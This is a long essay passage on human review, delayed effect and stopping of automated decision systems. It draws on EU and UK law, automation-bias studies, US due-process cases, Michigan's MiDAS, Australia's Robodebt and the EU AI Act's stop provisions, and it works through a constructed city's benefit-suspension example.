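The directive also deals with two conditions that the guidelines on Article 22 don't spell out. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems effectively, and those people must have the authority to override automated decisions and protection from dismissal, discipline or other punishment for doing their job. The directive doesn't say how many people are enough or how long a decision should take. A platform could still have a human approve a list of hundreds of decisions a day, and a court would have to decide whether the human had really taken them.

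Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Citing the news site EUobserver, Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few had already met parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted three countries, the same ones without Lithuania. They put the number of people in the EU who work through apps at about 43 million.

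In the other 23 countries, a courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform until national law implements it. Until then, a suspended courier has to rely on the GDPR and existing national employment law. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission has urged governments to act swiftly. Some courier unions fear that the new laws could leave workers worse off. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour law.

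### The British test

In the UK, by contrast, a decision is fully automated under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. So an employer who automatically rejects every applicant below a certain score can't avoid the rules by having a manager sign the list.

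The Act makes the test explicit but weakens the consequences of failing it. British law used to prohibit most fully automated decisions with significant effects, as EU law still does. Since 5 February 2026, British law has generally allowed them with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox describes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for especially sensitive data.

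A British firm whose reviewers only rubber-stamp automated decisions may therefore still be allowed to make those decisions, but it will probably have broken the law by not offering the safeguards. The important review then comes after the decision, at the person's request, so the person has to know that they can ask for it. PPC Land notes that an AP survey in the Netherlands found that nearly two in five people were unaware of their right to human intervention.

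The British data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the new test on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) sets out how organisations can tell whether the rules apply to them, and *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, summarises some of the guidance's criteria. Reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. People who design or build the system don't count as reviewers, because their work ends before the system makes any decision about a real person. If they did count, any organisation could claim human involvement, since every automated system has had people involved at some point.

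In its draft *ADM impact assessment* of May 2026, the regulator, the ICO, acknowledged evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, expected final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

### Do reviewers catch errors?

These rules all rely on reviewers with authority, training and information to notice when the software is wrong. Psychologists have long doubted that reviewers will. They use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough.

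*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), a German study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, shows how strongly automated suggestions can influence human reviewers. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a standard category of cancer risk. They saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong, and had full authority to disagree. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced did so only 20% of the time, and the most experienced 45%.

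Training people to use AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with the help of a language model. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half received sound recommendations, and half received ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 85% and the second 73%. The trial was small, but the second group was free to ignore the model.

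The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments, using decisions closer to those that most concern regulators. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues recruited about 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They followed both systems equally often, so human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the first. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased, but participants' own prejudices still affected them.

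In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. The authority to override may not help much if reviewers don't know what they are supposed to use it for.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2025 American experiment on résumé screening. Their 528 participants chose equally qualified candidates of different races at about the same rate when they worked without AI or with an unbiased AI. When a simulated AI strongly favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases.

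The way an organisation sets up the review also affects how many errors people catch. Jacob Beck and colleagues, in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Some participants had to correct any errors they flagged, and they accepted more wrong suggestions. The constructed city could easily create the same problem if a caseworker can confirm a suspension with one click but has to fill in a form to restore a payment. Beck and colleagues also found that participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

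*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found more encouraging results outside the laboratory, at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to show wrong scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could form their own view of the case from the caller's account and the family's records. They were also experienced, and mistakes had serious consequences for children.

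In these studies, the rate at which reviewers catch errors depends on the task, what else the reviewer knows, and how often the software is wrong. The last factor is a problem for the constructed city, where a caseworker who handles 80 suspensions a day would see about eight wrong ones. If she approved all 80 without reading them, she would still be right 90% of the time, and she would seldom learn about the other eight. The city couldn't tell from her accuracy whether she was paying attention, so it would have to plant known errors among her cases.

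### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, draws a radical conclusion from evidence of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world, including the GDPR. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments want to use algorithms for important decisions, although the algorithms can be inaccurate, biased or blind to individual circumstances.
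2. Many policies deal with these risks by requiring human oversight, which protects people only if the overseers can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
3. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. They defer to wrong outputs, and when they do override the software, they often replace a right answer with a wrong one.
4. The policies nevertheless create the impression that someone has dealt with the risks. Agencies can adopt algorithms that would otherwise be unacceptable, and can blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.
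5. Human oversight policies therefore legitimise flawed systems without fixing them.

Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the agency, not remove humans and let the software decide. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and that experiments support its proposed form of oversight. He thinks the public should then be able to review and reject the plan.

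Green's argument depends mostly on the third premise, which most of the newer experiments support, although Allegheny County is a counterexample. Most of the experiments are limited as evidence about appeals, because the participants worked alone from a file and nobody told them that the software might be wrong about this particular case. A reviewer who hears an objection has more to go on. When the tenant tells her that the €4,400 included back pay and sends a payslip to prove it, she only has to check that claim against the payslip, not discover the error herself. Green's argument is therefore much stronger against routine sign-off of every decision than against review after a challenge.

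Another reply is that oversight can improve. Levitina accepts that human reviewers can be biased, poorly qualified or too trusting, and concludes that organisations should regulate them as carefully as the software. They should set standards for reviewers' skills, assess their performance, and include both in the impact assessment the GDPR already requires. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman would start earlier, with the design of the system. Green could answer that an agency shouldn't rely on either proposal until an experiment has shown that it works, which seems fair.

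The fourth premise, a claim about politics, is harder to test because we would need to know which algorithms governments would have rejected if they hadn't been able to promise human oversight. Still, a city council could plausibly ask whether "a person checks every case", hear that one does, and move on to the next item.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May 2026 that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had questioned the usefulness of keeping a human in the loop. They suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more. The UK's senior managers regime already provides such accountability in banking, but it doesn't get a wrongly refused customer's application reviewed.

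### Five minutes and fifteen seconds

The constructed city could respond to criticism by promising that a human will check every suspension before the money stops. Suppose it assigns five reviewers who each work seven hours a day. They have 2,100 minutes in total for 400 cases, or 5.25 minutes per case without breaks or meetings.

In that time a reviewer can open the file, read the software's reasons and perhaps compare the March income with earlier months. She can't call an employer or wait for a tenant to find a payslip. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, five reviewers can handle 70 cases a day, and the city would need 29 to handle all 400.

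| Which cases the city reviews | Cases a day | Minutes per case with five reviewers | Reviewers needed at 30 minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every suspension | 400 | 5.25 | 29 |
| Suspensions after one unusual month of income | 70 | 30 | 5 |
| Only suspensions that a tenant challenges | 25 | 84 | 2 |

The middle row assumes that 70 of the 400 suspensions follow an unusual month. If most of the 40 daily errors are among them, as the tenant's back pay suggests, five reviewers spending half an hour on each of those cases would probably catch more mistakes than if they glanced at all 400. The city would have to check this assumption regularly, because the model may also make other kinds of mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

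Reviewing only challenged suspensions costs the least, and it gives the reviewer the tenant's evidence. But with the earlier figures, only 20 of the 40 wrongly suspended tenants object, so the other 20 never get a review. With seven reviewers, the city could spend half an hour on each unusual case before suspending payments and half an hour on each challenge afterward. The earlier reviews would prevent some missed payments. A later review could restore a payment, but the tenant might already have missed a rent deadline unless the city kept paying until the reviewer decided.

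## Delaying a decision before it takes effect

A hold postpones the date a decision takes effect, without changing the decision or stopping the system for everyone else. In the constructed city, a hold would keep payments going to the tenant whose back pay the software misread until a reviewer had decided her challenge. If she lost, the suspension would start a few weeks late. Without a hold, she could win and still miss her rent because her April payment didn't arrive until May.

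### Four forms of hold

| Form | What starts it | What ends it | In the constructed city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The organisation announces the decision | A fixed date, whether or not anyone has read the reply | A letter two weeks before the money stops |
| Hearing before loss | The organisation plans to take something away | Someone hears the person and decides | A caseworker talks to every tenant before the suspension |
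| Appeal that suspends the decision | The person objects | The reviewer decides the appeal | Payment continues until the reviewer answers |
| Automatic pause | A measurable condition occurs, without a request | A time limit or a check | The payment software holds the whole batch if the model suspends 600 people in one night instead of 400 |

Advance notice gives the least protection, because the notice period can end before anyone at the city has opened the tenant's reply. A hearing before every loss gives the most protection, but the city would again need 29 people to handle every case. An appeal that suspends the decision needs fewer staff because only people who object use it. It works only with advance notice, since a tenant who learns from her bank balance that her payment was stopped has already lost it. An automatic pause can help people who haven't noticed anything wrong, but it responds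 only to problems that someone thought to measure.

### Who goes without money during the wait

A rule that provides for a hold has to specify what happens during the hold, in the city's case whether the payment continues. An official who offers to "pause the case" could mean that the city will pause the suspension, which lets the tenant pay her rent, or that it will pause the payment while it investigates. The second leaves her with no money and gives the city little reason to hurry. Uber's temporary deactivations put drivers in the same position.

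Holding a payment sometimes protects a person better than letting it continue. For example, if a thief has copied someone's bank card, the cardholder is better off if the bank holds the transaction.

A hold also does little for people who aren't already receiving a benefit. If the city's software rejected a new applicant, she would go without the benefit whether or not the rejection was delayed. She would need a provisional payment, which is riskier for the city because it has never established that she qualifies.

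### Goldberg and Mathews

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without due process, and American courts have argued for decades about whether the person must get a hearing first. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court considered how New York City ended welfare payments. The city gave recipients seven days' notice and let them object in writing to a senior official. If the official confirmed the decision, payments stopped at once, and the recipient could get a full hearing only after that.

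The Court held that the city had to offer a hearing before it stopped welfare payments. The hearing could be informal, but the recipient had to be able to speak to an impartial decision-maker, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. Without it, someone entitled to welfare could lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and having to find money for food would make it harder to fight the decision. The Court accepted that the city would pay some people who weren't entitled and would probably never get the money back, but thought it could limit the cost by holding hearings promptly. Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were committing fraud.

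Six years later, the Court limited the rule. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned a disabled worker whose benefits ended after a state agency decided that he had recovered. The agency had written to him beforehand with its reasons and let him reply in writing. The Court held that this was enough and that the hearing could come later. It weighed three factors:

1. The private interest that the decision affects.
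2. The risk that the existing procedure takes it away wrongly, and how much an additional safeguard would probably help.
3. The government's interest, including the money and work that the safeguard would cost.

Disability benefits didn't depend on financial need, so the Court expected the average recipient to suffer less from losing them than someone on welfare would from losing theirs. Doctors' reports were also easier to judge on paper than a person's honesty. If full benefits continued until the hearing, nearly everyone would ask for one, and because welfare budgets are limited, other claimants might bear the cost.

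The first of these arguments seems the weakest. The Court acknowledged that a worker who eventually won would have waited more than a year. In his dissent, Justice William Brennan noted that the Eldridges had reportedly lost their home and furniture, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed. The evidence on the second factor was also poor. The parties put the reversal rate between 3.3% and 58.6%, depending on whether they calculated it as a share of all the agency's decisions or only of those appealed.

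American constitutional law wouldn't bind the constructed city, but the three factors are useful for assessing its system. The tenants are poor and the benefit pays their rent, so the private interest resembles the one in *Goldberg*. The second factor is closer to *Mathews*, because a payslip can settle a dispute about back pay without an oral hearing. A quick written review before the money stops might prevent most of those errors.

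Software also changes how the second factor applies. The Court wanted procedures to suit typical cases, not rare exceptions, but with software a city can often identify the exceptions in advance. If 35 of its 40 daily errors are among the 70 suspensions that follow an unusual month of income, half of those suspensions are wrong, compared with about 1.5% of the other 330. The city could reasonably delay the 70 and let the rest go ahead.

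A city makes a bad argument under the third factor when it cites a burden that it created by automating. If caseworkers used to suspend 50 people a day and software now suspends 400, the city may say that it can't afford to hear them all. But it automated the suspensions and not the hearings, and it could spend some of the savings on reviewers.

*Goldberg* also required officials to fit the hearing to people's abilities and circumstances. Landau and colleagues apply this to notices about automated decisions, which should help a person understand what she must present to contest the outcome. Thousands of people in Michigan never saw their notices, so the notices could not help them.

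### How Michigan took the money first

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). It looked for discrepancies in the records of people who had received unemployment benefits, decided whether they had committed fraud, and started collecting the money. According to *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2023 ruling by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, MiDAS used logic trees, which are chains of fixed if-then rules.

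When the software flagged someone, it usually sent a multiple-choice questionnaire. An earlier ruling in the same litigation, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, describes a ten-day limit for answering and a question about whether the person had intentionally given false information. Certain answers, or a failure to reply, led automatically to a finding of fraud. The questionnaire didn't explain why the software suspected the person. People then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final. After that, the agency could demand the benefits back with interest and a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds. *Technology and Public Law*, a book chapter on automated government, reports that 1,100 of the people accused filed for bankruptcy.

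The formal 30-day hold did not always protect people who protested in time. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud in December 2014 and demanded $19,910. He protested in time, and the agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund anyway. It did not read the information he had submitted until after that, and in September it declared its own findings void and returned the money.

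Teddy Broe missed the deadline because the agency had sent its messages to an online account he had stopped using after his benefits ended. He wrote to the agency to explain this, but a month later, in May 2015, it took his tax refunds. It decided in his favour in November.

The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015, and the state then reviewed the cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a first review of some of them had found the system wrong 93% of the time. The completed review is a better guide than this figure, which is still the best known. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), reviewers reversed 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings and 44% of 22,589 findings in which an investigator had been involved. The state began refunding $20.8 million.

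Most of the people whose fraud findings were reversed had been overpaid but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The 85% error rate therefore applies to fraud accusations, not to overpayments. None of these findings had been through an appeal. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 others, about 7% of the total, so the agency would have learned very little by waiting for people to object.

One common error resembles the hypothetical tenant's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency averaged them across the weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in a quarter before losing her job, the agency counted $500 for each of the 13 weeks, including those when she had no work and claimed benefits. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of reversals in cases with staff involvement to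 such averaging, so an investigator's review hadn't prevented the mistake.

### What the Michigan courts and settlements changed

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal lawsuit over computer-determined fraud cases in February 2017. Under the agreement, trained staff would review potential fraud cases, and the agency would send notices by post as well as email and delay collection while an appeal against a fraud finding was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

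Bauserman's own lawsuit took longer. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for due process violations. The court assumed for this purpose that the allegations were true, and the case settled before any trial. A court approved the $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). In *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, the plaintiffs' law firm, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, counts more than 3,000 people who can share the money, compared with the nearly 50,000 covered by the state's review.

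The people accused did less well in the federal case. A federal district judge in eastern Michigan had found that the forms didn't adequately tell people they were accused of fraud. But in 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted immunity to the two agency supervisors who were still defendants. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal, and had lost money only months or years later. The court held that no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate, and it didn't decide whether they were. It stood by its earlier view that *Goldberg* applies when a computer abruptly cuts off current benefits. American law therefore protects benefits someone is still receiving more clearly than money the state wants back.

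During the pandemic, the agency again collected money while people were appealing, this time for overpayments in general. Its rules mostly prohibited this, but the Michigan League for Public Policy, a research and advocacy group, explains that the agency's software couldn't distinguish closed cases from cases under appeal. In June 2022 a judge ordered the agency to stop collecting before appeals had ended, writing that it was "likely depriving plaintiffs of their right to due process", according to Michigan Public's *Judge grants preliminary injunction in lawsuit challenging UIA overpayments* (2022).

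That case ended in May 2025 with a $55 million settlement for more than 23,000 people. The settlement bars the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency from collecting until people have exhausted their appeals and had a chance to request a waiver, according to the agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025). In the constructed city, an engineer could prevent the same failure by having the payment software check for an open objection before it cancels a transfer.

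### Seattle's couriers and falling stock markets

Due process binds governments, so a delivery company can close an account without a hearing unless another law prevents it. Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance, in effect since January 2025, requires companies to give delivery and other app-based workers 14 days' notice before deactivating them, and to answer a challenge within 14 days. A courier who objects on the first day should get a reply while she is still earning. The EU's directive on platform work also allows two weeks for a reply, but that period can start after the account has closed.

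A company doesn't have to give advance notice for "egregious misconduct", which covers endangering someone's safety, threats and harassment, and intentionally causing economic harm. The exception makes sense for a courier accused of assaulting a customer, but it is more troubling for suspected fraud, given what happened to Uber's drivers.

Stock exchanges use automatic pauses, known as circuit breakers. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, trading ends for the day. The 15-minute pauses don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Trading paused at the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020.

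Nobody has to prove that prices are wrong before the pause begins, and everyone knows when it will end. The constructed city could copy both features by holding any batch of more than 600 suspensions until a duty officer has checked the data feed. This would catch a sudden fault in the data, but not the 40 wrong suspensions the city makes on a normal day.

A known threshold can also change people's behaviour. In January 2016 China introduced stock market circuit breakers at 5% and 7%, and on two days in their first week the market fell far enough to trigger both. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the exchange halted trading. The regulator suspended the scheme within days.

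### What a ten-day hold costs

Suppose the constructed city delays 100 benefit suspensions by ten days, ten of them wrong, and each tenant's benefit is worth €30 a day. The city pays €27,000 to the 90 tenants who aren't entitled to it, or €300 each, and spares the other ten a total loss of €3,000. If it recovers none of the overpayments, the delay is worth it only if a wrongly withheld euro counts at least nine times as much as an overpaid one. If it recovers 80%, the overpayments shrink to €5,400 and that threshold falls to 1.8 times.

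When money is withheld, a household without savings may have to borrow at high interest or fall behind on the rent, and an eviction costs far more than €300. Some people would still count a withheld euro for less than an overpaid one, because the city will repay the ten households once it discovers its mistake. I would accept a ratio of 1.8 for tenants on low incomes, but nine is much harder to defend. Much therefore depends on the recovery rate, and 80% may be optimistic. The Supreme Court expected little recovery in either *Goldberg* or *Mathews*, and taking money back from poor people also causes hardship.

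Shortening the hold doesn't change the ratio, since a five-day hold halves both sums. The ratio depends on the share of wrong decisions among the cases the city holds. The table applies the same calculation to one day's 400 suspensions, using the earlier figures for objections.

| Who gets the ten-day hold | Cases held (wrong ones) | Paid to people not entitled | Loss spared | Ratio with no recovery | Ratio with 80% recovered |
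|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 400 (40) | €108,000 | €12,000 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Tenants with an unusual month of income | 70 (35) | €10,500 | €10,500 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Tenants who object | 25 (20) | €1,500 | €6,000 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Tenants who object, with an easy online button | 150 (30) | €36,000 | €9,000 | 4 | 0.8 |

As with reviews, the city could sensibly hold decisions both for tenants who object and for everyone with an unusual month of income. The figures don't include reviewers' pay, which would matter most for the online button because it brings in six times as many objections.

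### Fraud, danger and gaming

Black's objection about fraud is serious, and a city could respond by denying a hold to anyone it suspects. MiDAS shows the danger of that exception, because the software produced the suspicion and was usually wrong about intent. If a fraud score can cancel the hold, the people most harmed by a false accusation lose its protection. The city should require a person to confirm specific evidence of fraud, such as a forged lease, before it stops payments without a hold. In less clear cases, it could pay the rent directly to the landlord during the hold, so the tenant keeps her home but receives no cash.

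Some decisions can't wait. *Goldberg* acknowledged that officials may seize food unfit to eat and hold the hearing afterwards. By the same reasoning, a delivery app may block a courier immediately after a credible report of assault. But the exception should depend on the harm that waiting would cause other people, so a €300 overpayment, which only costs the city money, should not qualify. When the exception applies, a review should follow within days.

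People may also object just to keep receiving payments, as the Court feared in *Mathews*. The table's last row shows what this could cost. The city could allow one hold per decision, ask the tenant for a reason, and let the reviewer end the hold early if she gives none. It shouldn't fine people for losing, because that would also deter those who are right but unsure of the rules. Faster review is a better remedy, since deciding in three days instead of ten cuts the overpayments by 70% and still protects the tenant until she has an answer.

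Agencies can exploit delay too. New York's rules required a hearing within ten working days of a request and a decision within another twelve, but its lawyers conceded in *Goldberg* that officials didn't meet these limits. The city saves money by being late if a hold expires after ten days whether or not the reviewer has decided, but not if it must keep paying until the reviewer decides.

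## Stopping a system that is making bad decisions

A stop halts a system, or its use for a class of decisions, until someone starts it again. Stops come in degrees, so an official who orders one has to say how much should cease. In the constructed city, the options would be:

| Degree | Example | Who could do it | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | The payment software rejects a suspension because the tenant's file has no rent figure | The software itself, or the duty officer | The other 399 suspensions |
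| One class of decisions | No automatic suspensions after an unusual month of income | The city | 330 suspensions a day |
| One deployer's use | The city takes the model out of use | The city, or a court or regulator with power over it | The same model in other cities |
| The product everywhere | The provider disables the model for all its customers | The provider, possibly on a regulator's order | Earlier suspensions, until someone reverses them |

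Stops vary widely in scope. Perez describes how Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it had begun producing racist and antisemitic messages. In 2022 a Brazilian court ordered a halt to one operator's use of facial recognition in São Paulo's metro. When Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023 over Autosteer, a driver-assistance feature, the cars all stayed on the road and received a software update with extra driver alerts and restrictions.

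A narrow stop does less damage, but the city can't choose one until it knows what is going wrong. If it knows that the model misreads back pay, it can stop suspensions that follow unusual months and let the rest continue. If it knows only that reversals tripled overnight, it may have to stop everything first and narrow the stop once it finds the cause.

### Why correcting single cases is not enough

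In the constructed city, 35 of the 40 wrong suspensions a day follow an unusual month of income, and restoring one tenant's payment doesn't change how the model processes the next tenant's record. Over a year of 250 working days, the city would make 10,000 wrong suspensions. If half of those tenants object and the reviewers get every case right, 5,000 people still don't get their money back, and the system is still making 40 mistakes a day at the end of the year. The remaining five daily errors may have nothing in common, such as a stranger's wages on one file and a mistyped rent on another. Correcting those one at a time is reasonable, and stopping the system to prevent them would mostly block good decisions.

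Correcting single cases can help a bad system survive. When an organisation concedes to the people who fight hardest, as Arkansas did over its home care algorithm, those most likely to bring a wider case have less reason to do so. In Australia, a tribunal cancelled debts one by one for years while the government kept issuing new ones by the same method.

### Robodebt

The Australian scheme later known as Robodebt began in 2015. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The department compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records, and if the two didn't match, it often relied on a calculation called income averaging.

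Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing in them. The software divides A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in a year and gets A$1,000 for each, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. Michigan's agency made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

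She could disprove the debt with payslips, but they might be several years old and her employer might no longer exist. Peter Whiteford, who reported on the method for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that averaging assumes steady earnings throughout the year. This is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially so for students, because the academic year and the Australian tax year start at different times.

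The government had early warnings that the method was unlawful. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. By the end of 2016 the scheme was being heavily criticised in public, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, began rejecting debts based on averaging. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that the method had no proper legal basis, and the department left it as a draft.

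Several bodies could do something about the scheme, but few could end it:

| Holder | Power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers and heads of the two departments | End averaging for everyone | They continued it until November 2019 |
| Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Cancel one person's debt | It did so repeatedly |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Investigate and recommend | A 2017 report recommended clearer letters and better help |
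| Federal Court | Rule on the law in a case that someone brings | It made an order in November 2019 |

The people who could have stopped Robodebt at any time were also responsible for delivering its expected savings. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging and several inquiries by oversight agencies. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at this level, and the department didn't appeal them. An appeal could have led to a public ruling that applied to more than one person.

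The government stopped the scheme before the Federal Court made its order, though the court is often credited with ending it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, concluded that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on that basis alone. On 27 November the court set aside the debt of one woman, Deanna Amato, with the government's consent. Her lawsuit had been pending since June and probably helped to force the government's decision.

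The published figures differ because they measure different things. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that there was a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, refers to more than 500,000 victims without explaining how they were counted.

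In August 2022, a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could summon witnesses. It heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and received more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In July 2023, the commission concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

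The Commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. That body might have exposed averaging years earlier. But if it had no power to halt a system, it would have had to persuade the ministers and officials who had already disregarded the tribunal.

### Four holders under the EU AI Act

Even if Robodebt had happened in Europe, the AI Act would probably not have applied. Its definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing an income by 26 is such a rule. The constructed city's model does fall under the Act, which gives four parties a role in stopping it:

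| Holder | What it may do to the running system | When | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer, Article 14(4)(e) | Interrupt it | The Act doesn't say | The overseer |
| Deployer, Article 26(5) | Suspend its own use | It has reason to think that proper use creates a risk | The deployer |
| Provider, Article 20 | Disable, withdraw or recall it | It has reason to think the system breaches the Act | The provider |
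| Market surveillance authority, Articles 79 to 83 | Order others to correct or recall it, and act itself if they don't | It finds a risk or a breach | The authority |

Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and leave it in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state. In the constructed city, the button should let payments continue, because a button that also froze payments already on their way to tenants would be dangerous to press.

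Article 26 requires the city itself to suspend use over risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, which can arise even when the city follows the instructions for use. Perez objects that the provider writes those instructions and that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to discover the risks. This is a serious problem for a hospital or factory that can't look inside a model, but less so for a benefits office, because tenants send it evidence. If reviewers reverse 15 benefit suspensions a day over back pay, the city arguably has a reason to act regardless of the instructions.

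The provider, by contrast, must act under Article 20 when the system doesn't conform to the Act, but a system could meet every requirement and still wrongly suspend 40 people a day. The provider is also judging its own product and could lose sales if it finds a problem.

Only the market surveillance authority is independent of both companies and customers, and it is the slowest. If it finds that a risky system breaches the Act, it orders the responsible firm or organisation to fix, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. Only if the firm or organisation fails to comply can the authority restrict or recall the system directly. The investigation would already have taken time, and during those 15 days the hypothetical city could suspend another 6,000 people, 600 of them wrongly.

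The authority can also demand measures against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, and can take a system off the market for formal defects such as missing documentation. These powers mostly concern whether a product may be sold, but they also cover systems already in use because the Act counts disabling a system as a recall. The authority has no access to the overseer's stop button and can't order anyone to press it.

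The Act connects the four mainly through duties to notify one another. Perez points out that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. In the constructed city, the head of benefits could tell the authority that she had suspended the model while a forgotten overnight job kept running it.

The amended *Article 113* postpones some duties to December 2027, including those of overseers, deployers and providers. The authority's powers have applied since August 2026, but it has few breaches to find until those duties begin. In the meantime, a data protection authority can use the GDPR to ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. That power covers simple software as well as AI, so it could also apply to a scheme like Robodebt.

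### Seven of forty rulebooks

Perez looked for requirements for stopping a system in forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from around the world. Only seven contain a binding one, which may be a power for public authorities to order a halt, a duty on private parties to carry one out, or a duty to build in a way to stop the system. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law.

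Seven out of forty understates how common stop requirements are in binding law. Thirteen of the forty are very similar American state laws on companion chatbots. About a dozen more are technical standards, corporate policies and other voluntary commitments, which can't impose binding duties. That leaves about fifteen other binding instruments, and nearly half of them have a stop requirement. Perez's list also omits the GDPR and general laws such as those on driving or employment discrimination.

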